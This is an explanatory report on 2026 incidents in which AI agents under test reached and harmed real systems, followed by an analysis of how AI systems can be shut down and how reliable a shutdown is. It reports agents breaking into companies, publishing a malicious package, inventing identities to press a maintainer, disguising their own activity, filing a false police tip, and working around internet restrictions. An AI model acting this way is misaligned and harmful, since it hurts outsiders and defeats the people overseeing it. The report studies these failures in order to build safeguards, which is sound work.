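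The models had been attempting "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the exercises. Anthropic's prompt wrongly said there was no internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither had checked the connection properly, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

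Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and hit the same company, which happened to share its name with the fictional target. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Early in its reasoning, it noted that this would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it could see showed the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic security checks removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

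In the sixth run, an internal research model failed to reach its assigned target, then scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the application was real.

No person stopped any of these runs, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. An off switch would have made no difference because everyone who might have used it, like Wiener's operator, did not know that anything was wrong.

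Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, even if the task gave it no reason to look for it, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it has the chance. The search also missed a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's machine. Anthropic found that run in August, along with other runs that had internet access, while gathering transcripts for METR.

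SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes that run. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, so the exercise was impossible to complete. It tried to quit eight times but had no working way to do so, and it looked for other ways to finish. It gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and viewed one person's personal information. According to SecurityWeek, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and considered that they might belong to an unrelated third party in 1%.

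Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a Claude model was looking for misconduct by Claude models.

### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", reasoning that the models had been misinformed about their surroundings and had done what a capture-the-flag exercise requires. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this and said it saw two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

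The change came partly from experiments in which Anthropic edited the evidence in front of the models and restarted them from chosen points in the original runs. If Mythos 5 had attacked PyPI only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, clearer signs that it was real should have stopped the attack. These signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to judge that the results came from a real system, so the model could read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

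In July, Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped its attack on its own. When Anthropic later restarted that run, the model usually continued the attack, so the original decision to stop may have been lucky. Opus 4.7 came out somewhat better, because it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

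Anthropic also built a simulated version of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a difference between the models than of how often any of them would attack a real system.

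### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same week. To compare two simulated computer networks, it had seven models attempt a security challenge on them in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

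In this case, AISI deliberately left the connection open so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker could. It also had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because nobody had thought this necessary for models with alignment training, and it had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI says it had accepted this trade-off for earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models became more capable.

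In the most serious run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it safely in an isolated environment. Agents also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code. One agent publicly posted offers of help to other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind.

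AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. AISI has not determined whether the agents believed, for part of the time, that they were in a fictional scenario, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed.

The misconduct began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code submission. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

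OpenAI's staff had also received an alert on 27 June and found its source, but they let the test continue. AISI's decision was easier in one respect, because its staff had found an attack on outsiders, while OpenAI's responders had so far seen trouble only on their own network. Even so, the comparison suggests that how quickly people stop a test can depend as much on what they are willing to treat as an emergency as on their tools. OpenAI has since told responders to pause suspicious activity unless they can quickly show that an alert is false.

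### A false murder tip and other real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents, which were less harmful but closer to everyday office work. In one, at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site that collects information about unsolved killings. Claude filled in the form, posing as somebody who remembered seeing a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

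Anthropic's preliminary view is that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms, and Claude had access to live websites where forms go to real recipients.

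The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and then ended the automated testing process responsible. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

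Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence. According to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic uses the term for when Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". For example, when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a way to run commands on the university's server and finished its calculations there. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of another form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. In two cases, Mythos 5 obtained public data that agencies charge for.

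Anthropic considers these incidents much less serious than the earlier break-ins and describes their real-world impact as minimal. That seems fair, though the police's own spam filter limited the harm in Philadelphia. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Configuration failures or alignment failures?

According to one reading, these were mainly configuration accidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes this view of Anthropic's security tests, where the models believed false information about their environment and did not decide to break out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the environment online. This reading has considerable merit, because the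 models used a connection that was already open, kept to the exercises they had been given and did not hide what they did. Anthropic still believes that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The way the test environments were configured explains how the models reached real systems better than it explains what they did there. Mythos 5 was far more willing to do harm in the simulated PyPI incident than its successors were in the same situation, which suggests that the open connection was not the only cause. AISI had opened its connection on purpose. Some of its prompts wrongly suggested that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. OpenAI's agents got past the barriers that were supposed to keep them in, rather than finding an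 open connection.

The other explanation is that the models were misaligned, meaning they did things their developers had tried to train them not to do. OpenAI accepts this for its own agents. It found that its research model cheated and probed off-limits systems more as training went on, because attempts that cheated sometimes scored well and training reinforced them. The model was therefore already acquiring these habits before anyone gave it ExploitGym. OpenAI also accepts that it had left out safeguards, so it treats the two explanations as compatible.

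Part of the disagreement is over what alignment requires. None of the models appears to have had a grand purpose of its own. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If an aligned model is one that pursues the goal it was given, most of these agents were aligned, even if they took that goal too far. A stricter standard also expects a model to respect limits that any reasonable person would infer, such as not breaking into another company to pass a test. The stricter standard is more useful because no operator can write down every limit. For example, Anthropic's instructions to Haiku 4.5 prohibited five kinds of action but did not cover the one that mattered.

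Both explanations apply to the tasks that could not be completed as intended, which appear in all four cases, though not in the police tip itself. ExploitGym contained 198 tasks that no model had solved, Claude's targets were sometimes unreachable, AISI's prompts were sometimes wrong, and web forms failed to load. The operator is at fault for setting an impossible task and the model for responding by attacking somebody else, although the early version of Opus 4.6 deserves some credit for trying to quit eight times. Designing tests so that an agent can report a broken task and leave would be an easy safeguard against both problems.

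The evidence so far suggests that Claude reached real organisations in Irregular's tests mostly because of configuration problems, while the incidents involving Mythos 5 and OpenAI's research model were mostly due to alignment problems. Both explanations support the case for safeguards.

Anthropic's change of mind matters more to that case, because a developer this uncertain about a model's motives after an incident can hardly rely on knowing them beforehand. Although the company had the transcripts, the models and the means to rerun the incidents, within six weeks it had substantially revised its explanation of why its models acted as they did. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The revised explanation is also provisional, and METR has agreed to investigate the four break-ins independently, with access to confidential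 information from Anthropic's staff.

### What the incidents say about ordinary use

Testers had removed protections that customers' agents normally have, and in most of the tests had told the models to attack something. The results are therefore limited evidence of how an agent behaves when a customer asks it to book a flight or repair a program. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. AISI notes that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four break-ins is unlikely unless someone has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

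These cautions are reasonable, but the October cases weaken them a little. Most of those tasks had nothing to do with hacking, and in one of the two cases involving paid data, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for the company's own work, not for an evaluation. The harm was slight, but the agents showed the same habit of working around obstacles. Even a hundredfold reduction could still leave many incidents, because customers run agents far more often than testers do.

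The known incidents are probably an undercount. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI made an announcement, and Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in. A developer that has not searched its transcripts would not know whether it has had similar incidents.

The table compares the four cases, using the police tip to represent Anthropic's October disclosure.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's security tests | AISI's security test | Anthropic and the police tip |
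|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Exploit given flaws in software | Retrieve a flag from a fictional target | Solve a challenge on a simulated network | Invent and perform example tasks on random web pages |
| **What the system apparently believed** | That a scorer would reject flags it had not earned; many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope | That real systems were simulated or part of the exercise, often against the evidence | Unclear; AISI calls the evidence mixed | That it was producing example content |
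| **Main missing safeguards** | Reliable isolation, live monitoring of the agents' reasoning, normal product protections | Closed internet connection, live monitoring, normal classifiers | Limits on internet use, purpose-built live monitoring, normal classifiers | A rule against submitting forms, or a barrier between the test and live websites |
| **What it reached** | 41 Hugging Face servers, four private code repositories, credentials; also OpenAI's own research cluster | Real organisations' systems in seven runs, including live data and credentials | Open-source maintainers and other real people | A police tip form |
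| **Who noticed, and when** | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, eight days after the break-in began | Anthropic, between a few days and seven months later, after OpenAI's disclosure | AISI, about three days after the misconduct began | Anthropic, after 72 days |
| **How long the stop took** | Over five and a half hours from the alert to the first stopped runs; ten days to the last known model shutdown | Nobody intervened; the runs had already ended | Within an hour of the alert | Anthropic ended the testing process after finding the tip |

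## What does it take to switch an AI system off?

AISI ended its test within an hour of the alert, while OpenAI took ten days to shut down the last known model, partly because it had far more to stop. The parts of an AI system often run on different organisations' machines, so stopping one can leave the others running. Some bills would require developers to keep a shutdown capability, but that phrase could mean anything from closing one program to disconnecting a building.

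Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The harness runs on the wholesaler's server, and the model runs in an AI developer's data centre. The agent has digital keys to the wholesaler's bank account and email. A clerk notices that the agent has paid some invoices twice and wants to switch it off.

### From one program to the whole building

The quickest step is to end the agent's process, the running copy of the harness. Anyone with administrator rights on the server can do this in seconds. It breaks the loop between the model and its tools, so the agent takes no further steps. However, many servers have supervising software that restarts any program that stops unexpectedly, because most such stops are crashes. The administrator has to turn that software off too. Any helper agents on other machines keep running, and anything the agent has already sent to somebody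 else, such as an email or a payment order, still goes through.

Revoking the agent's credentials reaches further, because a cancelled key stops working for every copy and helper that holds it. The wholesaler can cancel only the keys it issued, so the bank has to cancel its own. Changing a password may not close open sessions, so somebody has to end those too. An agent can also do a good deal without credentials. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, sent its false murder tip through a public web form.

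The wholesaler's network staff can then disconnect the server. Since the model runs elsewhere, this also cuts the harness off from the model. Programs on the server keep running, though, so a script the agent wrote earlier could go on deleting local files. The staff may also lose remote access to the server unless they have kept a separate route into it.

The wholesaler cannot stop the model, but the developer can, either by closing the wholesaler's account or by taking the model out of service for everybody, which would also halt the agents of customers who had no problem. Even that might not stop this agent, because a harness can send its next request to another company's model, as the law professor Thinh Nguyen pointed out. Businesses often set this up so that a supplier's outage does not interrupt their work, and a safety shutdown would trigger the same switch. The developer may also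 have lost track of a copy, as OpenAI had of the one it found on 29 July.

The model service runs on chips, which the data centre's operator can reset or turn off. This clears the weights from the chips' memory but leaves the stored file intact. In large data centres, scheduling software may then move the interrupted work to spare chips, so the operator has to cancel the job as well.

Cutting the power to an AI system is hard because engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts. Batteries take over at once and typically last for several minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators often have fuel for a day or more. If a government followed Brian Clegg's suggestion and shut down the power station, nearby homes would lose power long before the data centre did. To stop the site, its staff would have to disconnect the batteries and generators too. They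 could also switch off a single rack, a cabinet of servers, if they knew which one was running the system. Neither step would stop servers in the developer's other buildings.

Locking away the weights prevents a restart. The developer can withdraw access to the stored file, or encrypt it and divide the key between two people. Copies already loaded into memory keep running until someone stops them, so this step has to accompany the others. It also works only on copies the developer controls. Nobody can recall stolen weights or an open-weight model that people have downloaded, so everyone who runs a copy would have to stop it separately.

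A narrow measure can work better than a wider one. Closing a data centre would do enormous collateral damage and might still leave the wholesaler's harness running with another model. Ending the process and cancelling the bank key would probably stop the payments within minutes, if somebody knew where the process was running and which keys it held.

### Preparing to pull the plug

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on 20 August 2026 for organisations that build or run AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, they should make sure they can halt autonomous activity immediately, including by restricting network access and, when necessary, communication with the infrastructure that runs the model. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds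 that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" once anyone detects or reports an incident.

Much of the remaining advice makes such a stop easier. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity. If the wholesaler's agent had borrowed the clerk's login, cancelling that login would lock her out too, and the bank's records would not show which of them had made a payment. Short-lived credentials expire even if everyone forgets to revoke them. Infosecurity Magazine adds that organisations should count software keys, delegated permissions, remote-login keys and open sessions as part of an agent's potential "blast radius". An administrator could use the same list to check that all of the agent's access has been revoked.

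The NCSC also suggests running the agent and the model on separate machines where possible, which gives an operator more than one place to intervene. It wants outsiders to be able to tell easily whose agent is contacting them. After Hugging Face cut off the intruding agents, OpenAI took another week to connect the break-in with its own test. Identifiable traffic might have shortened that delay, though agents trying to avoid notice could have hidden its origin.

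The decision about how much autonomy the agent needs is more basic and comes before all of this. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes a range from agents that only make suggestions to agents that act entirely alone. This choice also affects shutdown. If the clerk had to approve every payment, she could stop further payments by doing nothing, whereas an agent that pays on its own continues until somebody stops it.

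Earlier NCSC guidance advised organisations to decide before deploying an agent who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, commenting on the August advice in Professional Security, said that person must be able to act "immediately, without a meeting". Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had warned after the summer's incidents that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough.

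Most of these measures are established security practice. The NCSC expects formal guidance to replace its interim advice, and it warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape a sandbox. The stop mechanism should therefore be outside the sandbox, on equipment the agent cannot reach.

### Stopping at once or under control

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machinery defines three categories of stop. In a category 0 stop, the control system immediately cuts power to the moving parts. In category 1, it brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. In category 2, it brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

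Some machines become safe sooner if their power stays on while they stop. A heavy grinding wheel may coast for minutes after its motor loses power, but a powered motor can brake it in seconds. Designers choose the stop category based on what the machine will do during the stop.

For an agent, ending the process in the middle of a step resembles category 0. This suits an agent that is attacking someone's servers, because every further step may do harm. But if the agent is halfway through moving customer records between two databases, an abrupt stop could leave some records in both and others in neither. A controlled stop would refuse new tasks, finish or undo the current transfer, save a record of the work, and then end the process and cancel the agent's credentials. Pausing the agent while it keeps its access resembles category 2, which is useful for a quick check but a poor way to handle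 an emergency.

If an AI model carries out the closing steps of its own controlled stop, the operator is relying on the system that may have gone wrong. Ordinary software should therefore carry out those steps, with a time limit after which it ends the process even if they are unfinished.

An abrupt stop can also harm people who depend on the system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. If a hospital uses an agent to sort incoming scans so that radiologists see likely strokes first, and the agent stops without warning, urgent scans may wait behind routine ones until someone notices. The safe state there is a working manual queue, with staff who know they have to take over. If the hospital has not practised this handover, shutting the agent down may be too dangerous for patients.

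Switching off an AI system can disrupt an electricity grid in two ways. First, the grid operator may rely on the system to predict demand or schedule power stations. If so, it needs a simpler method ready for when the system stops. Second, the data centre may use as much power as a city. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, so disconnecting it suddenly could disturb the supply to everybody else. If there is time, the data centre should reduce its load in stages and warn the grid operator.

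*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) recommends circuit breakers for power grids, stock markets and supply chains, so that an AI system's actions do not cause one failure after another. These protections would also help after a shutdown, and an authority that knows the grid can cope without an AI system has less reason to delay shutting that system down.

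### The payments after the stop

The wholesaler has now ended the process and cancelled the keys. Since noon, the agent had issued 60 payments, of which 45 were correct. Seven were duplicates that have already reached genuine suppliers. Two went to a fraudster who had emailed the agent new bank details for a supplier. The last six are duplicates that the bank already has orders for and will send on Monday morning, even though the agent is off, unless somebody cancels them.

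The clerk should first get a complete list of payments from the bank, because the agent's own log may be incomplete or falsified in places, as some of the OpenAI agents' transcripts were. She should then compare each payment with an approved invoice and with the bank details that the wholesaler held before the agent started work.

Each group of wrong payments needs a different remedy. The bank can cancel the six pending orders. The seven suppliers can return the extra money or deduct it from the next bill, which may take weeks. For the two fraudulent payments, the wholesaler's bank has to ask the receiving bank to freeze and return whatever is left. Instant transfers arrive within seconds, so the fraudster may have moved the money before the clerk noticed. The wholesaler also has to make both payments again, because the real supplier is still waiting for its money.

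A faster stop would have reduced the number of wrong payments but would not have reversed any of them. The operator therefore needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit. Delaying actions that are hard to undo also helps. If the bank had held every payment to a new account for a day, both fraudulent payments would still have been pending.

A minor Australian case had the same problem. In an August 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Switching the assistant off would not have restored her place. What an agent leaves behind can also help other agents, as AISI found when later agents used accounts that an earlier one had created.

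### Off switches in the chips

The measures so far depend on the cooperation of whoever owns the machines. Some proposals would let an outside authority, such as a government regulator, stop AI chips in a data centre it does not control.

A kill switch in the strict sense is a command that makes a chip stop. With an operating licence, the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. In a typical design, the regulator issues a digitally signed licence for a fixed period or a fixed amount of computation. The chip checks the signature using a code stored in a secure part of its hardware, then counts down, and slows or halts when the licence runs out. The regulator can shut down a data centre by not renewing its licences.

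Like train brakes, a licence is fail-safe, because the chips stop if their owner blocks a renewal, whereas they would keep running if the owner blocked a kill command. But with a 30-day licence, a dangerous system could run for up to 30 days after the regulator decided to stop it. A one-hour licence would cut that delay to an hour at most, but a fault lasting more than an hour in the regulator's own computers could halt every licensed chip, including those that hospitals use. Licences are therefore better suited to enforcing a rule slowly than to handling an emergency.

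These mechanisms were also far from ready when Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assessed them in 2025. They gave controls built into the hardware their lowest grade for readiness, meaning that these lacked even functional prototypes. They gave the same grade to models that can run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights much harder to use. They gave the highest grade, meaning no technological hurdles, to controls that a data centre applies to its own equipment.

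The main objection to a universal off switch is that it would be a valuable target. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that kill switches create single points of failure. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA accepts optional software that the customer controls, but calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". It kept to that distinction in December 2025, when it introduced software that lets data centres track the location of their chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* (2025) reports that the software has no kill switch.

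NVIDIA's technical point is sound, although the company has a commercial interest in making it, since customers may avoid chips that a foreign government can disable. Anyone who stole a regulator's signing key could issue licences to banned users, and anyone who disabled its licensing service could stop chips across a country. Designers could reduce the danger by requiring several organisations to sign each licence and by making unlicensed chips slow down before they stop. They could not remove it, because the mechanism is meant to stop many chips at once. The objection is much weaker for a switch that works only inside one data centre, because a thief could do only local damage.

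### A system with copies everywhere

Barnett and colleagues say that shutting down a dangerous AI system is relatively straightforward technically if it runs only in data centres. It would be much harder if copies had spread to personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, because investigators would have to find each copy, perhaps by tracing network addresses. Barnett and colleagues think this could be effectively impossible, so they also propose making it harder for a system to spread. For example, cloud providers, online banks and freelance work sites could check that new customers are real people.

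In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, considers what options would remain if this failed. The paper assumes an AI system that has spread or is about to spread around the world, is outside human control, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. Vermeer chose three responses because they might have global reach and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone.

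The most destructive way to switch off an AI system is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, causing sudden high voltages in wires that can destroy electronics. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre conductor. But a building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the field tenfold, and nobody can predict the damage to real data centres without trying it.

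This approach would also take many weapons. One explosion would produce a field above 75% of full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 explosions. They would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one. Meanwhile, other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for an attack and retaliate. The pulses might also do more damage to the power grids and communications that people need than to the AI system.

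A second option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer examines three ways to do this:

- **Withdrawing routes.** The large companies that carry traffic between networks could stop announcing the routes to their addresses. Nearly all of them would have to do it at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- **Closing the address directory.** Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Many other computers keep copies of this information, so most lookups would probably fail only after about a day. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly.
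- **Disconnecting cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would remain.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise this without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems for as long as it lasted.

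The third option is to release other AI tools against the dangerous system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the system needs. He also considers "hunter/killer" AI, which would search for the system's copies and delete them. A hunter with whole data centres to run on might have an advantage over an opponent that had to steal computing power, but the restrictions that kept it under human control might also make it too weak to win. The designers of digital vermin would want an off switch for when the crisis was over, but the dangerous system might find that switch and use it first.

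Vermeer finds none of the three options reliable. He considers the AI tools more likely to work than the other two, but highly speculative. His paper is a preliminary analysis without experiments, and much of its pessimism comes from assuming a very capable opponent. A less capable one might depend on website names or fail to find new routes. His conclusion also applies only to last resorts, because he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which he thinks would probably be better whenever authorities can identify specific targets.

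Vermeer recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries before one begins. Countries that had prepared together could respond locally and nationally at the same time, with many ordinary shutdowns instead of one drastic global action. They would need to know where the relevant chips are. Barnett and colleagues found no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but they warn that tracking will become harder the longer governments wait.

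## How fast and how reliable must a shutdown be, and who orders it?

A shutdown prevents harm only if it comes in time. A person or a program has to notice that the system is going wrong, decide to stop it and carry out the stop. Together, these steps must take less time than the system needs to do something that nobody can undo:

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>

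The time limit for a shutdown starts when the system begins to go wrong. The wholesaler whose agent paid invoices twice had until Monday morning to cancel the six pending orders, but only seconds to stop an instant transfer to the fraudster.

Operators can also meet the condition by lengthening the time to harm. Copying a one-terabyte file of weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic can therefore gain more time than an on-call team could save by answering alerts faster.

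### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error that took about 45 minutes to stop. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). A few days earlier, a technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Customers' orders triggered this function, which no longer kept count of the shares it had already traded. While handling 212 small orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

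From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, and exceeding it did not stop the trading.

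People noticed the problem almost immediately and spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and acting. Technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made matters worse because the old function then started on those servers too.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. In a case like this, each minute of delay adds to the loss, so a shutdown has no single deadline. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". One of the firm's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much money, but the order system had nothing similar.

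Knight had also missed a chance to fix this. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk kept using test data after a drill, and it then changed only that desk's system. The SEC (2013) criticised the firm for reacting too narrowly to such events. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings.

### OpenAI's response times

In July 2026, OpenAI had about three days to stop its agents after they got back on the internet and before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began, so even an instant shutdown at that point would have been too late for Hugging Face, although it would have spared some of OpenAI's own systems.

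OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to OpenAI, the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the breach if somebody had then stopped the run. The estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight about this incident.

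A second case suggests that better detection is not enough. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring caught this after about 15 minutes and that a human reviewer began work three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half more hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and that staff were confused about whether they should stop it.

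Most of OpenAI's delay in July came before anyone noticed the problem, but in September most of it came afterwards, as at Knight. The consequences were trivial because the agent was only asking a chatbot for help with its task. An agent copying private data could have finished in that time.

Some incidents are not detected in time for anyone to decide on a shutdown. Mediafax also describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out on 11 August, 54 days later, when it reviewed its models' past activity.

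### The chance that a stop fails

A shutdown mechanism may also fail when someone tries to use it. Because it is rarely used, the main danger is a hidden failure, which goes unnoticed until the next test or emergency. For example, an emergency script may still list last year's servers, or an engineer's account may have lost the permissions it needs.

Engineers measure the reliability of a shutdown mechanism as the chance that it fails when needed. Suppose hidden failures occur at random, at a rate of *λ* a year, and staff test the mechanism every *T* years. On average, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests. The chance that the mechanism is broken at any moment is therefore roughly *λT*/2, provided failures are rare. With 0.02 hidden failures a year, yearly tests give a chance of 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, and monthly tests reduce it to about 0.0008.

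Adding a second mechanism helps a great deal if the two fail independently. If staff test both on the same day each year, the chance that both are broken is (*λT*)²/3, or about 0.00013. This is slightly more than 0.01 × 0.01 because both mechanisms are most likely to be broken just before the next test.

Now suppose 10% of failures disable both mechanisms at once, perhaps because both depend on the same login service. The probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures add about 0.0001, for a total of about 0.0011.

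| Arrangement | Chance that the stop fails |
|---|---|
| One mechanism, tested yearly | 0.01 (1 in 100) |
| One mechanism, tested monthly | 0.0008 (1 in 1,200) |
| Two independent mechanisms, tested yearly | 0.00013 (1 in 7,500) |
| Two mechanisms with 10% shared failures, tested yearly | 0.0011 (1 in 900) |
| The same two, with their yearly tests six months apart | 0.0006 (1 in 1,800) |

With these figures, testing one mechanism every month is more effective than buying a second and testing both once a year. Staggering the tests of two mechanisms costs almost nothing and roughly halves the risk, because testing either one can reveal a fault they share. A test is only useful if staff check that the system stops and stays stopped. Confirming only that the command was sent would miss software that restarts the program a few seconds later.

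The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had a shared failure of this kind on 25 February 1983. Either of two circuit breakers could shut down the reactor on an automatic signal, but neither opened, because poor maintenance had left the same part sticking in both. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, which worked because the manual control also triggered a separate release mechanism in each breaker. The automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had realised, because an operator had pressed the manual control at almost the same moment.

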